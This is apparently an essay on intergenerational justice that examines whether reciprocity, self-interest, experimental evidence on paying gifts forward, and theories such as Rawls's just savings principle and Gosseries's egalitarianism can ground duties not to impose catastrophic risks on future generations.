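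The threat from the younger generation lasts longer, because people need support until they die, but it depends on costs. If workers expect to receive less from their successors than they pay to their elders, they may do better to stop paying and save for themselves. This becomes more likely when each generation is smaller than the one before. Reglitz adds that the young might find a better way to provide for old age, and that a scheme based on self-interest would then give them no reason to stay. He cites Brian Barry's remark that such arrangements are "no more than truces", which last until one side thinks it can improve its position.

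Punishment also requires a record of who did what. Li and Lukyanov (2025), in *Intergroup cooperation and reputation for honesty in an OLG framework*, model people who live for two periods and play one prisoner's dilemma with a stranger in each. Selfish players always defect when old, as in Heath's game. When young, they cooperate only to avoid a public mark for having cheated someone who cooperated. Honest players cooperate unless their partner carries the mark. When the gain from cheating is large enough, adding honest players can reduce cooperation, and erasing some of the marks doesn't help. This kind of reputation gives people a self-interested reason to cooperate only while they have another encounter ahead.

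### Making support for the old depend on investment in the young

The economist Antonio Rangel takes these limits into account and still finds a way for selfish generations to invest in the future. His model in *Forward and Backward Intergenerational Goods* (2003) divides each life into youth, middle age and old age. In every period, the middle-aged decide how much to spend on "backward" goods, such as pensions, which benefit people who are now old, and on "forward" goods, such as environmental protection, which benefit only later generations.

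Selfish people deciding only about forward goods would spend nothing on them, because they can benefit from earlier investments but not from their own. Backward goods differ because each generation pays for its elders and later receives the same support. Rangel links the two. The middle-aged support the old only if the old, when middle-aged, both supported their own elders and made the required investment. A generation that neglects the investment gets no support in old age, and the next generation then carries on as before.

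Suppose supporting the old costs each generation 10 and is worth 25 to it later. The exchange leaves it 15 better off. It would rather spend up to 15 on forward goods than lose this support, so the link can sustain any investment up to that amount. (Rangel's general condition is that a generation must be at least as well off paying for both goods and receiving support as it would be paying for neither and receiving none.)

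Rangel's mechanism is more believable than Heath's in one respect. Under Heath's trigger strategy, people punish a defector by ending cooperation for everyone, including themselves. In Rangel's version, the people who withhold support keep the money, and only the offending generation suffers, for one period.

The same idea could protect the soil in Arrhenius's game. People could agree to stop cooperating if anyone uses the fertiliser, whether or not it does any harm. Someone with one period left would then get 9 + 3 = 12 by using it and 6 + 9 = 15 by leaving it alone. The two younger people would lose even more, so only the oldest would want to use it. This rule could deter even a small gamble, because the punishment doesn't depend on harm. But people could just as rationally follow the original trigger strategy, which lets the gamble go ahead. Self-interest keeps people following whichever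 of the two rules everyone expects, but it gives them no reason to adopt the one that protects posterity.

Rangel accepts that his model has many equilibria, including some in which nobody invests in the future. The amount of investment the link can sustain also doesn't depend on how much good the investment does. In the example above, selfish generations could maintain a sea wall that costs 12 and is worth 20 to later people, but not one that costs 16 and is worth 1,000. Rangel shows that delays and risks don't matter either, so the link can support projects that pay off only after centuries as easily as quicker ones. But for the same reason, selfish people have no incentive to direct the money towards the gravest dangers.

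The link also depends on the young being willing to leave the old without support. Suppose the law guarantees the old half of their support, which costs 5 and is worth 16. The other half costs 5 and adds 9, so a generation that neglects its investment now loses only 4, and the link can sustain an investment of at most 4. If the law guarantees full support, a generation loses nothing by neglecting its investment, so selfish people invest nothing. Rangel finds that compulsory support for the old crowds out voluntary investment in this way, whereas a legal minimum for forward goods increases the investment that generations can sustain. He notes that present generations unfortunately have an incentive to introduce the first kind of law but not the second.

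Finally, people must know whether their elders kept the agreement. Rangel cites Venkataraman Bhaskar's result that cooperation disappears in games of this type if each generation can see only what a limited number of its predecessors did and nobody chooses at random. To judge whether their parents were right to withhold support from their grandparents, people need to know how the grandparents behaved, and judging that behaviour requires knowing what came before it. A public pension system keeps records that go back a long way, but few societies have comparable records of the risks each generation took.

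## Checking whether people do pay debts forward

Selfish generations would protect remote people only under special conditions, and even then they might settle into a pattern that protects nobody. But many people are not purely selfish, and those who know what earlier people did for them may want to do the same for others. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people behave this way.

Experimental results can't show whether the debt exists. Heirs might owe something to the next generation even if they all spent their inheritances on themselves, and those who passed an inheritance on might simply be generous. The results can help test whether people who are unmoved by a stranger's needs will still honour a debt. If they will, the chain gives people an additional motive to help, even where the stranger's need already gives them a duty to do so. An experimenter has to compare people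 who received something from a predecessor with similar people who did not, because she could otherwise mistake ordinary generosity for repayment.

### Following a predecessor's example

*A Golden Rule over Time* (Wade-Benzoni, 2002) reports four studies of situations where a present generation must give up benefits or accept burdens for the sake of later people. The behaviour of earlier generations influenced how the present one treated its successors. *The Egoism and Altruism of Intergenerational Behavior* (Wade-Benzoni and Tost, 2009) reviews this work and gives two reasons for the influence. Participants with generous predecessors reported a sense of obligation and a need to "repay the debt". They also took their predecessors' behaviour as information about what was appropriate.

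Only the sense of obligation fits the descending model, because a person can follow an example without owing anyone anything. *The Social Contagion of Generosity* (Tsvetkova and Macy, 2014) likewise distinguishes recipients who pass generosity on from observers who copy it. The difference may not matter to someone who just wants later people to do well, but it matters to the philosophical claim, because people who copy their predecessors would copy selfish ones too.

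A later set of experiments suggests that gratitude plays some part. According to Medical Xpress (2018), Min Bang, Christy Zhou Koval and Wade-Benzoni found that knowing the previous generation meant well influenced people more than whether its decisions had turned out well for them. This fits poorly with the descending model, whose maxims mention only what a generation received. It is also discouraging for climate protection, because concern for us was not why earlier people left the climate stable.

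### Gifts between strangers

Chuan and Zhang (2025), in *Pay It Forward*, come closest to isolating the effect of receiving a gift. Their game has three players, A, B and C, and uses chips worth $1 each. A starts with three chips, B with one and C with none. A may pass a chip to B, who receives two, leaving A with two chips and B with three. B may then pass a chip to C on the same terms. In the control game, A starts with two chips and can't give any away, and B starts with three. B therefore faces the same choice with the same amounts of money in both games, and the only difference is whether some of her chips came from A.

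The researchers ran the game online in 2021 and analysed the answers of 403 people. Each participant decided what to do in every role and situation before learning which one would count for payment.

| B's situation | Chips B holds | Share who give to C |
|---|---|---|
| Control game | 3 | 44.7% |
| A gave, and B could not have given otherwise | 3 | 53.1% |
| A gave, and B could have given anyway | 3 | 54.1% |
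| A refused to give | 1 | 23.3% |

Receiving a gift raised giving by eight or nine percentage points, and income can't explain the increase. But nearly 45 percent of participants gave without having received anything from A, so most of the giving in this game can be explained without a debt. The effect is also too weak to sustain a long chain. If 54 percent of people passed a gift on at every link, the chance of five consecutive people doing so would be less than 5 percent.

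Chains were also hard to start, with only about 40 percent of participants giving as A. A might have been expected to give more readily than B does in the control game, since A's gift could go on to help C as well. Chuan and Zhang think A was reluctant because B might keep all three chips and end up richer than A. The same reluctance could arise between generations, because people who expect their successors to be richer may see little reason to make sacrifices for them.

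### A shared pool that a few people can ruin

Most of what one generation leaves to another depends on many people's decisions at once. Hauser, Rand and colleagues modelled this with a game in *Cooperating with the future* (2014). Each generation is five people who share a pool of 100 units, from which each person may take up to 20. If they take 50 or less in total, the pool refills for the next generation; otherwise, all later generations get nothing. After each generation there is an 80 percent chance of another one. Players gain nothing by leaving units in the pool, because the people who benefit can't repay them.

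In the version without rules, which involved 480 people recruited online, 68 percent took no more than their fair share of 10. But only 4 of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation were still full. Two were full in the third generation and none in the fourth. In most groups a minority had emptied the pool.

The researchers then had each group vote, with every member receiving the median of the five proposals. All 20 pools survived for as long as their games lasted. Voting helps because the pool survives if at least three members choose 10, whereas without a vote all five must. In a simplified calculation where each person independently has a 68 percent chance of choosing 10 and otherwise chooses 20, the pool survives about 81 percent of the time with a vote and about 15 percent of the time without one.

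Voting also changed what people chose. The share who proposed 10 or less rose to 88 percent, apparently because they no longer feared that others would make their restraint pointless. In the simplified calculation this raises a pool's chance of surviving one generation from 81 to about 99 percent. Over fifteen generations the difference is enormous, since a pool would have a 4 percent chance of lasting at the lower rate and about an 80 percent chance at the higher one. (Hauser and colleagues simulated fifteen generations from their participants' actual decisions and got 84 percent.)

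The vote had to bind everyone. When it bound three people and the other two could take what they liked, only 1.5 percent of simulated pools lasted fifteen generations. Voting also became less effective when people had to give up more. Each 10-unit reduction in the amount a group could safely take lowered a pool's chance of surviving by about 15 percentage points.

This game is closer to imposing a risk than a simple gift is, because someone who takes 20 units exposes later players to a chance of loss that also depends on what the other four take. But the main comparison is between ways of making the decision, and it doesn't test whether people take less when their predecessors left them a full pool. The experiment is good evidence that many people care about those who come later, and that their concern achieves little without a rule that restrains the rest. It is much weaker evidence that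 they are repaying a debt.

### Remembering what ancestors gave up

The free-rider argument for the descending model appeals to earlier people's sacrifices. In *Reflecting on Sacrifices Made by Past Generations Increases a Sense of Obligation*, Watkins and Goodwin (2020) had participants reflect on what people endured in the Great Depression and the Second World War. Doing so made participants feel a stronger moral obligation to future generations, and gratitude accounted for the link.

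The University of Massachusetts' *Asking if behavior can be changed on climate crisis* found that the feeling had no substantial effect on environmental attitudes or motivation, and that reflecting on past sacrifices also made some people feel unworthy. When the researchers pooled their five experiments, they found a small but statistically significant increase in willingness to make sacrifices for the environment. But Watkins told Medical Xpress (2019) that the increase might be too small to use, and that people who want action on climate change might do better to contact their local representative.

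Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024) similarly call the wider experimental research inconclusive. In some surveys, people who feel responsible for future generations also do more for the environment, but a survey can't separate the effect of feeling responsible from the effect of being the sort of person who recycles and worries about posterity.

Law and Syropoulos (2025) asked how many future generations people think we ought to consider. In five preregistered studies with 3,876 Americans, emphasising how people are connected across time increased the number. That is encouraging for anyone who wants the chain to reach beyond our grandchildren. But Wade-Benzoni and Tost argue that people are more generous to later members of a group they identify with, and a person can feel connected to her successors in this way without thinking that she owes them for anything.

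### Gifts within families

Laboratory games last for minutes and involve small sums, so family gifts and bequests are a useful check. Arrondel and Masson (2006) survey mainly French and American evidence in *Altruism, Exchange or Indirect Reciprocity* and argue that indirect reciprocity across three generations explains several patterns that the usual theories miss. This explanation predicts that families will repeat the same type of transfer. For instance, people whose parents helped them buy a home would tend to help their own children buy one.

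The main rival theory is altruism, in which parents give because their children's welfare matters to them. Laferrère (1999), in *Intergenerational Transmission Models*, explains that this theory predicts that altruistic parents, as long as they are giving something, will divide the family's total income the same way whoever earned it. Suppose a parent earns 100, a child earns 40, and the parent wants the child to have 40 percent of the total. She gives 16, which leaves her with 84 and the child with 56. If 10 of the child's income moved to the parent, she would give 26, and both would end up with the same amounts as before. Arrondel and Masson report that real parents compensate for such differences much less than the theory predicts.

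The other standard theory is exchange, in which children give care and attention in return for their parents' gifts. Arrondel and Masson object that researchers can't observe anything parents give in return for their children's money or time. They also find that what parents give their children depends partly on what the grandparents gave, which a theory about two generations can't easily explain.

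But habit would explain that resemblance equally well. A woman whose parents paid for her studies may pay for her son's because that is what parents do in her family. According to Neuroscience News, the cognitive scientist Rebecca Saxe suggests that people in unequal relationships find it easier to follow a precedent, because they then don't have to keep track of what happened last time. Shared circumstances could produce the same pattern without a habit. In every generation, farming families pass on land and rich families have more to give.

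Comparing siblings would help to separate these explanations. Suppose two sisters grew up with the same family habits and background, but only one received help with her first home because her parents happened to have some money that year. If she later helped her children more than her sister helped hers, that would be better evidence of a debt. Researchers would still have to check that she wasn't simply richer because of the gift. Chuan and Zhang solved this problem in their game by keeping everyone's money the same.

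Evidence from families is also limited because parents who pass on what they received give it to their own children, whom they love. Under the descending model, people should leave something for everyone in the next generation. A parent could carefully preserve her daughter's inheritance while depleting the fisheries that other people's children will need.

### Whether paying forward could survive competition

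People do sometimes pay gifts forward. *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2024) helps examine whether the habit would last among people who copy whatever behaviour benefits them most. In its model, members of a population meet repeatedly in pairs, and each can help the other at some loss to themselves. They may decide whether to help by direct reciprocity, reputation-based reciprocity or generalised reciprocity, which is the biologists' name for paying forward.

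All three can keep everyone cooperating if people meet often enough, but generalised reciprocity allows very little forgiveness. Suppose helping takes 1 unit from the helper and gives 5 to the recipient, and the game goes on indefinitely. The table applies the researchers' formulas to populations of different sizes. It shows how high the chance of being helped after refusing someone can be before selfish people have a reason to stop helping.

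| People in the population | Direct reciprocity | Generalised reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 50% |
| 50 | 80% | 7.5% |
| 500 | 80% | 0.8% |

The reason is that the punishment goes to the wrong person. Under direct reciprocity, if you refuse to help me, I refuse to help you. Under generalised reciprocity, I refuse to help the next person I meet, who in a large population is probably not you. My refusal must pass through many other people before it harms you, so a selfish person loses little by refusing to help.

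The researchers then simulated populations in which people mostly imitate those who do well and rarely try new strategies. People who cooperate by paying forward do as well as those who cooperate through direct reciprocity, so paying forward can spread by chance. Once it has spread, defectors can exploit it and take over, and cooperation seldom recovers. Letting people pay forward therefore reduced cooperation in most of the cases they tried. When people tried new strategies at a moderate rate, cooperation was stable but relied on direct reciprocity.

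Generalised reciprocity is even less likely to evolve across a line of generations. In the model, a kindness can come back to the person who started it because everyone keeps meeting. With the parameter values above, cooperation requires a more than 20 percent chance that two people will meet again, and that chance is zero for people whose lives never overlap. Other models allow generalised reciprocity to evolve, but they add something that keeps cooperators together, such as small groups or kinship.

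Pal and colleagues recognise that this seems to conflict with the experiments in which people do pay gifts forward. They suggest that the behaviour may have emerged for reasons other than material gain, and cite a neurological study that links it to empathy. That fits Chuan and Zhang's results. Their model with altruism, reciprocity and a dislike of inequality accounted for 90 percent of participants, but only 30 percent once they removed altruism. If empathy keeps people paying forward, though, the chain depends on the concern for others that it was supposed to work without.

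### After bad treatment

For anyone worried about risk, whether people who inherit a danger go on to endanger others matters more than whether kindness spreads. In *Paying It Forward* (2014), Gray, Ward and Norton tested how people behave after a stranger treats them greedily. In their first experiment, 100 people recruited at subway stations and tourist spots each had $6 to share with an unknown future participant. Some first opened an envelope holding $0, $3 or $6, supposedly what a previous participant had left them out of another $6. A control group received no envelope.

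People who had received nothing gave an average of $1.36, less than the control group. People who had received all $6 gave $3.71, more than the control group but not significantly more than people who had received an equal share. In three more experiments, participants divided pleasant tasks, such as making free associations to words, and tedious ones, such as circling the vowels in a foreign text.

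| What participants could pass on | Number of participants | Average after greedy treatment | Average after generous treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 100 | $1.36 | $3.71 |
| 2 pleasant tasks | 60 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 4 pleasant tasks | 96 | 1.04 | 1.92 |
| 2 pleasant tasks, after viewing abstract art | 165 in both versions | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| 2 pleasant tasks, after reading cartoons | 165 in both versions | 0.78 | 0.71 |

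Gray and colleagues conclude that people pass on greed more than generosity. They base this partly on how closely people matched the treatment they had received, which exaggerates the difference. Someone who got nothing can match that by giving nothing, while someone who got $6 would have to give away everything. Comparing people with a control group is fairer, and it still supports a weaker version of the conclusion. In both experiments with a control group, people treated greedily were less generous than the control group, but people treated generously were more generous in only one of them.

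In another experiment with 100 people, a die roll first gave participants either $6 or nothing, and a stranger then treated them greedily or generously. The stranger's behaviour clearly affected what participants gave, but the die roll did not. If the same holds between generations, people who inherit a danger from their predecessors' recklessness may behave worse than people who inherit an equal danger from nature.

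Greedy treatment put people in a bad mood, and reading a few cartoons was enough to stop them from passing the greed on, which suggests that they passed it on because of their mood. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were acting on a principle, such as the argument that having faced a danger permits us to impose one, because reading cartoons would not change whether the principle applied. Perhaps people in a bad mood are quicker to use permissions they think they have, but the simpler explanation is that they were annoyed and took it out on the next person.

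Chuan and Zhang's participants were also much less generous after a refusal, when only 23.3 percent gave. Giving would then have meant handing over their last chip, so poverty may explain much of the drop. In practice resentment and poverty often come together, because reckless predecessors are likely to leave a generation with both, and its successors lose out whichever is the cause.

People may also feel cheated when nobody meant to cheat them. Wade-Benzoni and Tost describe experiments in which participants judged what one generation should leave to the next. Those in the later generation thought a larger amount was fair than those in the earlier one did, and neutral advisers largely agreed with them. Suppose each generation thinks it fair to leave 50 but expects to receive 60. Each then feels shortchanged by 10 while believing it treats its own successors properly, and some will use the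 grievance as a reason to leave less than 50.

People also appear to take more care when they might do serious harm. In six experiments reported in *Leaving a Legacy* (Wade-Benzoni, Sondak and Galinsky, 2010), people treated later generations more generously when allocating burdens than when allocating benefits. Allocating burdens made them feel more guilt and shame, and worry more about how they would be remembered. Wade-Benzoni and Tost add that uncertainty made people more generous if later people might receive nothing, but had no effect if later people were sure to receive something. A risk of total ruin may therefore restrain people more than a risk of moderate loss.

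None of these experimenters gave people an inherited chance of ruin and let them choose what chance to pass on. In Hauser's game, people who inherited an empty pool had no decision to make, so we can't tell whether they would have emptied a full one out of resentment. In the envelope experiment, people who had received nothing still gave $1.36 on average. If their successors responded in the same way, one greedy act would have little effect after a few links. But every participant also received a fresh $6 to divide. A generation that inherits a ruined fishery gets no fresh stock of fish, and its successors will inherit the damage even if nobody acts out of resentment.

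## Other grounds for duties to future people

Chain reciprocity is too unreliable to protect anyone several links away, and self-interest protects remote people only when their ruin would also hurt the living. Philosophers have proposed several other reasons to protect future people. Some of these reasons reinterpret reciprocity, and others don't rely on it.

To see what these proposals imply about risk, suppose a generation can adopt a technology that would make its members much richer and raise the stock they leave from 100 to 150. The technology also has a 5 percent chance of permanently ruining the world after they have all died.

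### Why the living might need successors

The non-reciprocity problem assumes that future people can do nothing for us. Samuel Scheffler questioned this in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) by imagining that everyone becomes infertile, though nobody now alive dies any sooner. Scheffler thinks people would lose confidence in the value of much of what they do. A cancer researcher who doesn't expect a cure in her lifetime would have no one to finish her work. Novelists would lose their future readers, and members of a club or a nation would have nobody to take over its traditions. He suspects that even games and music would give less pleasure.

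In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler describes present and future people as mutually dependent. Future people depend on us for the conditions of their lives, and we depend on them for our confidence that our activities are worthwhile. He therefore counts reciprocity among our reasons to take their interests seriously, without trying to reduce those reasons to self-interest.

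The philosopher Fausto Corvino thinks Scheffler overestimates how much people's motivation depends on the distant results of their work. In his version of Scheffler's story, aliens spread an undetectable infertility virus. They tell only a cancer researcher and threaten to kill her if she reveals it within a year. She knows her work will never cure anyone, but she still has her salary, her colleagues' respect and the pleasure of solving hard problems. Corvino thinks these could be enough to keep her working. Once everybody knows about the virus, however, investors and governments stop paying for the research. He concludes that we need future people mainly for economic reasons.

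His story also shows a weakness in both views. While the virus is secret, everyone except the researcher still enjoys the benefits of having successors, even though there won't be any. The benefits come from expecting future people to exist, not from anything those people do. So a generation that hid a growing danger from itself could enjoy all these benefits while destroying the long future it expected.

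### Corvino's economic argument

Corvino (2023) argues that much of today's investment makes sense only if people not yet born will use or pay for the results. Companies develop products for future customers, and governments borrow money that future taxpayers will help to repay. One of his examples is the Channel Tunnel, which more than 15,000 workers built between 1988 and 1994 for £9.5 billion. Lenders provided four-fifths of the money, and the tunnel company paid its first dividend only in 2009. Investors expected fares from passengers who had not yet been born, so in a sense those passengers helped to pay the workers.

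Most of these passengers overlap with the people who built the tunnel. To extend the argument to remote generations, Corvino imagines astronomers announcing that the sun will explode in 2100. By 2070, people of working age would find it hard to borrow for long periods, so they would have less reason to honour their predecessors' debts. A potential bond buyer in 2040 would foresee this and might spend the money instead. The absence of people in the twenty-second century would therefore harm people who die long before it begins. Like Heath's argument about the fertiliser, this one reasons backwards from a known end, so it offers much less protection against a catastrophe that may never happen.

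Corvino proposes a principle of "transgenerational sufficiency", which requires us to leave future people well enough off that we can reasonably expect them to be able to continue the projects we have started or carried on. The duty holds only as long as the burden of meeting it is no greater than the value of this expectation to us. The required level rises with the number of long-term projects under way, so a generation could, oddly, reduce what it owes by planning less far ahead.

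Corvino tests the principle on the choice between limiting global warming to 1.5°C and allowing 2°C. In one projection he cites, average income per head in 2100 would be 5 percent lower at 2°C than at 1.5°C. People who were 5 percent poorer could presumably continue most of our projects. Corvino accepts that, if the savings to us outweighed our losses, his theory would not treat the choice as a matter of justice. He answers that nobody knows which projects our successors would abandon, so all long-term investment would become riskier.

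But investors often accept a small risk in return for slightly more interest. Even if the technology in our example could ruin the world at any time in the next century, a 5 percent chance spread evenly over that period is about 0.05 percent a year. A lender would need roughly 0.05 percentage points of extra annual interest to make up for it. The living would hardly notice this cost, and they would be much richer. Corvino's principle therefore seems to permit the gamble.

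Wiseman (2025), in *On synchronic direct intergenerational reciprocity*, denies that the relation Corvino describes is reciprocity. Theories of justice as reciprocity come in two main kinds. In one, self-interested people bargain with full knowledge of their own strengths, while in the other they bargain on fair terms that remove arbitrary advantages. Wiseman argues that neither kind is about the relation Corvino describes, and that neither would lead generations to agree to transgenerational sufficiency in a contract. He extends the criticism to every theory in which future people directly benefit us in the present, which would include a bargain based on Scheffler's scenario.

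The criticism seems right, because the unborn can't offer or withhold anything. Corvino could reply that we get less from them if we treat them badly, since we then have less confidence in the future. But a farmer also gets less from a field if he exhausts the soil, and this gives him a good reason to look after the field without making him owe it anything.

If people have posthumous interests, future people can choose whether to benefit the dead. Suppose a film director longs for critical recognition but dies without it, and a new generation of critics then rediscovers her. On this view, their recognition makes her life go better. Corvino points out that this assumes something can be good for a person who never experiences it, and that many people care little about what happens after their deaths beyond the fate of their families and friends.

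Posthumous interests also don't reliably protect against risk. The director has a reason to want films and critics to survive, so she may oppose the gamble. But an inventor whose greatest wish is for her technology to transform the world has a posthumous interest in going ahead.

### Rawls's just savings principle

Rawls asked what principles people would choose in an "original position", where they don't know their own wealth, talents or place in society. They also don't know which generation they belong to, but they know they are all contemporaries. Earlier generations have already saved for them or failed to, and nothing the choosers agree on can change that. So if they care only about themselves, they will agree to save nothing for later generations.

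Rawls at first avoided this result by treating the choosers as "heads of families" who care about their descendants. Barry objected that justice can't depend on parental feeling. Such feeling also probably wouldn't extend far enough, since people may make large sacrifices for their grandchildren without caring much about a hazard that will appear in three hundred years.

In the later version, the choosers must adopt a savings principle that they would want all previous generations to have followed. Suppose each generation can give up 10 so that the next receives 15. Contemporaries who decide only for their own generation will keep the 10. But if they choose a rule for every generation, each one after the first gives up 10 and receives 15, so they have a reason to choose saving even if they don't love their children.

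As Gentile and Sacconi explain, David Heyd objects that if one generation breaks the rule, later generations cannot correct the injustice. Rawls could answer that he was asking which principle is just, assuming everyone complies, not how to make people comply. Heyd is more persuasive if his point is that the duty to follow the rule isn't based on reciprocity. Each generation has to follow the rule it would have wanted others to follow, even if its predecessors left it nothing, so the duty doesn't come from having received a gift.

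Heyd would rely on solidarity with the future instead. But solidarity depends on whether people happen to identify with their successors, so it faces the same objection as parental love. It may explain why many people want to protect the future, but it doesn't give everyone else a reason to do so.

One can extend Rawls's later test from saving to risk, as Rendall did with nuclear weapons, by asking which gambles we would have wanted earlier generations to take. We can easily approve too many, because we know from our own existence that none ended humanity, and we enjoy the gains from those that succeeded. To apply the test fairly, we have to imagine not knowing whether we live before or after a catastrophe. A rule permitting such gambles would also have applied to every generation before ours, so the risks would have added up. Someone who might be born late would have good reason to reject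 that rule unless the gains met a very serious need.

A poor society might have such a need. Rawls already requires societies to save until they can support just institutions, which takes resources from early generations that may be poorer than any later one. Gosseries defends this sacrifice by arguing that basic liberties take priority over economic equality, and that democracies may be more likely to survive as they become richer. The priority of basic liberties might also allow a poor society to accept some danger to establish secure institutions. But it would count against the gamble for a rich society that already has such institutions, because the gamble puts them at risk for the sake of more wealth.

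### Respect among fellow citizens

Reciprocity need not mean that people exchange things of similar value. Gentile and Sacconi find a second, "noncomparative" sense in Rawls, in which citizens show reciprocity by treating one another with respect as free and equal people. Christie Hartley, in an argument they summarise from 2026, uses this sense to extend our duties to people we will never meet:

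1. Citizens of a liberal democracy share the project of maintaining a society in which free and equal people respect one another.
2. They expect later people to inherit this project and continue it.
3. They recognise that those people will have the same "inviolability founded on justice" that citizens now recognise in one another. In Rawls's theory, this is a status that even the welfare of society as a whole can't override.
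4. What they do now affects whether later people will be able to carry on the project.
5. So, to be faithful to the project they share with their contemporaries, they must take account of how their actions affect later people.

Hartley bases the duty on reciprocity between living citizens, which avoids the problem that future people can't give us anything in return. She accepts that generations whose lives never overlap can't literally work together. But her account raises a question about whom we wrong when we break the duty. If living citizens owe it only to one another, they seem able to release one another from it by voting unanimously to impose the risk on future people.

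Hartley could answer that citizens can't waive the inviolability of people who don't exist yet. This is a good answer, but it suggests that we would wrong future people directly, whether or not we shared a project with our contemporaries. Appealing to the project might still help persuade someone who doubts that merely possible people can have claims. Hartley can argue that if this person already accepts that she must respect her fellow citizens, she has committed herself to protecting their successors too.

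Respect for inviolability rules out one common defence of the gamble, that the total gain outweighs the danger. But it can't rule out every chance of ruin, because almost anything a government does carries some tiny risk of disaster. A 5 percent chance seems far too high and one in a billion seems acceptable, but respect for inviolability gives us no way to decide where between them the limit should be.

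In Karnein's account, by contrast, the generations themselves cooperate on one long project, as the builders of a medieval cathedral did. Those who laid the foundations needed others to add the roof a century later, and these later builders needed the foundations. Because each group contributed something that the other's work required, this is closer to ordinary reciprocity than Hartley's argument is.

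But later people didn't choose the project and may not want a cathedral. A very general goal, such as maintaining just institutions, is easier to attribute to everyone, but it makes what each generation must contribute less clear. Shared goals give us a strong reason not to risk ending the project for private luxuries. They are less helpful if the project itself is dangerous. For example, people who regard technological progress as humanity's common goal might see the gamble as their contribution to it.

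### Claims that need no shared practice

Reglitz thinks the search for a connection between us and future people is a mistake. He begins with the widely shared belief that we owe them more than the conditions for a minimally decent life, especially since we know how much we influence the world they will live in. He then argues that theories based on social practices can't explain why we owe them more than that.

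Thomas Nagel derives the duty to treat citizens equally from the fact that the state forces its laws on them. Someone who leaves her descendants a hotter climate reduces their options but doesn't force them to obey anything. Reducing people's options isn't enough for coercion. As Reglitz points out, people who marry also remove an option for anyone else who might have wanted to marry them. Miriam Ronzoni's theory requires fair background conditions for people who make agreements, including adequate resources, alternatives and some bargaining power. Future people have no bargaining power over us and no alternative to the world we leave them, and it is uncertain whether they will have adequate resources.

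Theories based on mutual benefit, such as Heath's, face a different objection. Even if a chain of cooperation included everyone who will ever live, it would do so only by luck. We can imagine a person outside it and ask whether we could justly leave her with a barely decent life. Reglitz thinks we could not, and that her usefulness to us is the wrong reason for giving her a claim. Like a severely disabled person who gives nothing back, she has a claim because she has interests of her own.

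He also argues that practices need external limits. Nobody produced the atmosphere by cooperating, and how much carbon it can safely absorb doesn't depend on who takes part in which practice. A defender of practices might say that a generation acts unfairly if it takes more than its share of such goods, but we can't identify that share without first knowing what each generation is entitled to.

Reglitz's argument is convincing for anyone who shares the belief he starts from. Someone who thinks justice requires only a decent minimum for outsiders could keep a theory based on practices and regard anything more as generosity. Reglitz also leaves open how much future people should have, so his argument alone doesn't settle whether we may take the gamble.

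He does endorse a test from the contractualist philosopher Rahul Kumar that can be applied to it. Under this test, we must be able to justify our choices to each person they affect, using a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. We owe future people this justification simply because they are human. If the technology would mainly provide luxuries for the living, someone born after the ruin could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it.

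Suppose instead that it would cure diseases that would otherwise kill 20 percent of every later generation in childhood. Each person in those generations would exchange a 20 percent chance of an early death for a 5 percent chance of living in a ruined world. She might reasonably accept that, although she would have to consider that the ruin would be permanent and would affect everyone she cared about. Under both Kumar's test and Hansson's criterion, a risk is easier to defend when the person exposed to it shares in an important benefit. Kumar's test doesn't require her to give anything in return.

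The answer also depends on whether we imagine justifying the risk before or after the outcome is known. Beforehand, we can tell people born in 2200 that they have a 95 percent chance of a better life. If the gamble fails, that will be little comfort to the people who actually live then. But if we considered only the people who turn out to be unlucky, we could hardly justify taking any risk.

The philosopher Tiziana Andina rejects reciprocity for a related reason. In *Beyond Rawls*, she argues that classical theories of justice are unsuitable for problems between generations, where the parties are not always in a symmetrical relationship. In *Revisiting Ontology to Reshape Transgenerational Justice*, Andina (2026) proposes "vertical justice" within a "transgenerational civitas", a political community of past, present and future people. The dead influence this community through the institutions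 and culture they left, and the living make its decisions. Future people can't act, but Gentile and Sacconi explain that they provide a standard by which the living should judge their own actions.

Treating past, present and future people as a single political subject is risky, because we could then defend the gamble as if it were an operation on one patient. A patient may reasonably accept a 5 percent chance of dying in an operation that is likely to make the rest of her life much better. But she risks her own life, while the people who adopt the technology will be dead before it can do any harm. Andina can avoid this defense of the gamble by insisting that future people's interests provide a separate standard. She would then need to specify how much danger that standard allows, which we can't work out just from the fact that future people belong to the community.

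### Equality between generations

Gosseries proposes a more definite alternative. As a luck egalitarian, he thinks society should compensate people for disadvantages they didn't choose. Nobody chooses when to be born, so he thinks that once a society has secure just institutions, each generation should normally leave exactly as much as it inherited and give any surplus to its own worst-off members. He argues that if every generation did this, the worst-off people in history would be better off than under any other arrangement.

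The exception is a foreseeable disaster. If we know that an earthquake will hit the next generation but not ours, Gosseries thinks we must save enough to prevent our successors from being worse off than we are. In the table, a generation inherits 100, and the earthquake will destroy 20 of whatever that generation leaves. The figure of 90 for basic needs is again arbitrary.

| Rule | Least owed if no disaster is coming | Least owed if an earthquake will destroy 20 |
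|---|---|---|
| Descending model | 100 | 100 |
| Gosseries's egalitarian rule | 100, and no more | 120 |
| Leave enough for basic needs | 90 | 110 |

Gosseries observes that indirect reciprocity doesn't seem able to require a generation to pass on more than it received. His egalitarian rule does require this, because it is based on how well off the next generation will be rather than on repaying a debt. For the same reason, it covers harm from old emissions as well as from earthquakes, so we would have to protect our successors even from damage that our ancestors caused.

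The bottom row is close to the definition of sustainable development in the United Nations' 1987 Brundtland report. That definition requires people to meet their own needs without preventing later people from meeting theirs. Gosseries objects that this standard lets a rich generation run down its inheritance and ignores smaller disadvantages, such as being born without a finger. But when a disaster is coming, a rule about needs can demand more than reciprocity does.

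The earthquake in this example is certain. If it were only 5 percent likely, equality wouldn't determine exactly how much we should save. We could set aside 20, but there would be a 95 percent chance that the next generation ended up with 120 while today's poor had gone without. If we set aside only 1, the average loss, an earthquake would leave the next generation with 81. An insurance scheme between generations could adjust these amounts afterwards, but only if the people who had too much were still alive to pay.

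A reserve would not help after the kind of ruin our technology might cause, because the ruin would destroy the reserve too. An egalitarian could object to either outcome of the gamble. If it succeeds, later people get 150, but some of that wealth could have gone to today's poor. If it fails, people who had no say in the decision get a ruined world.

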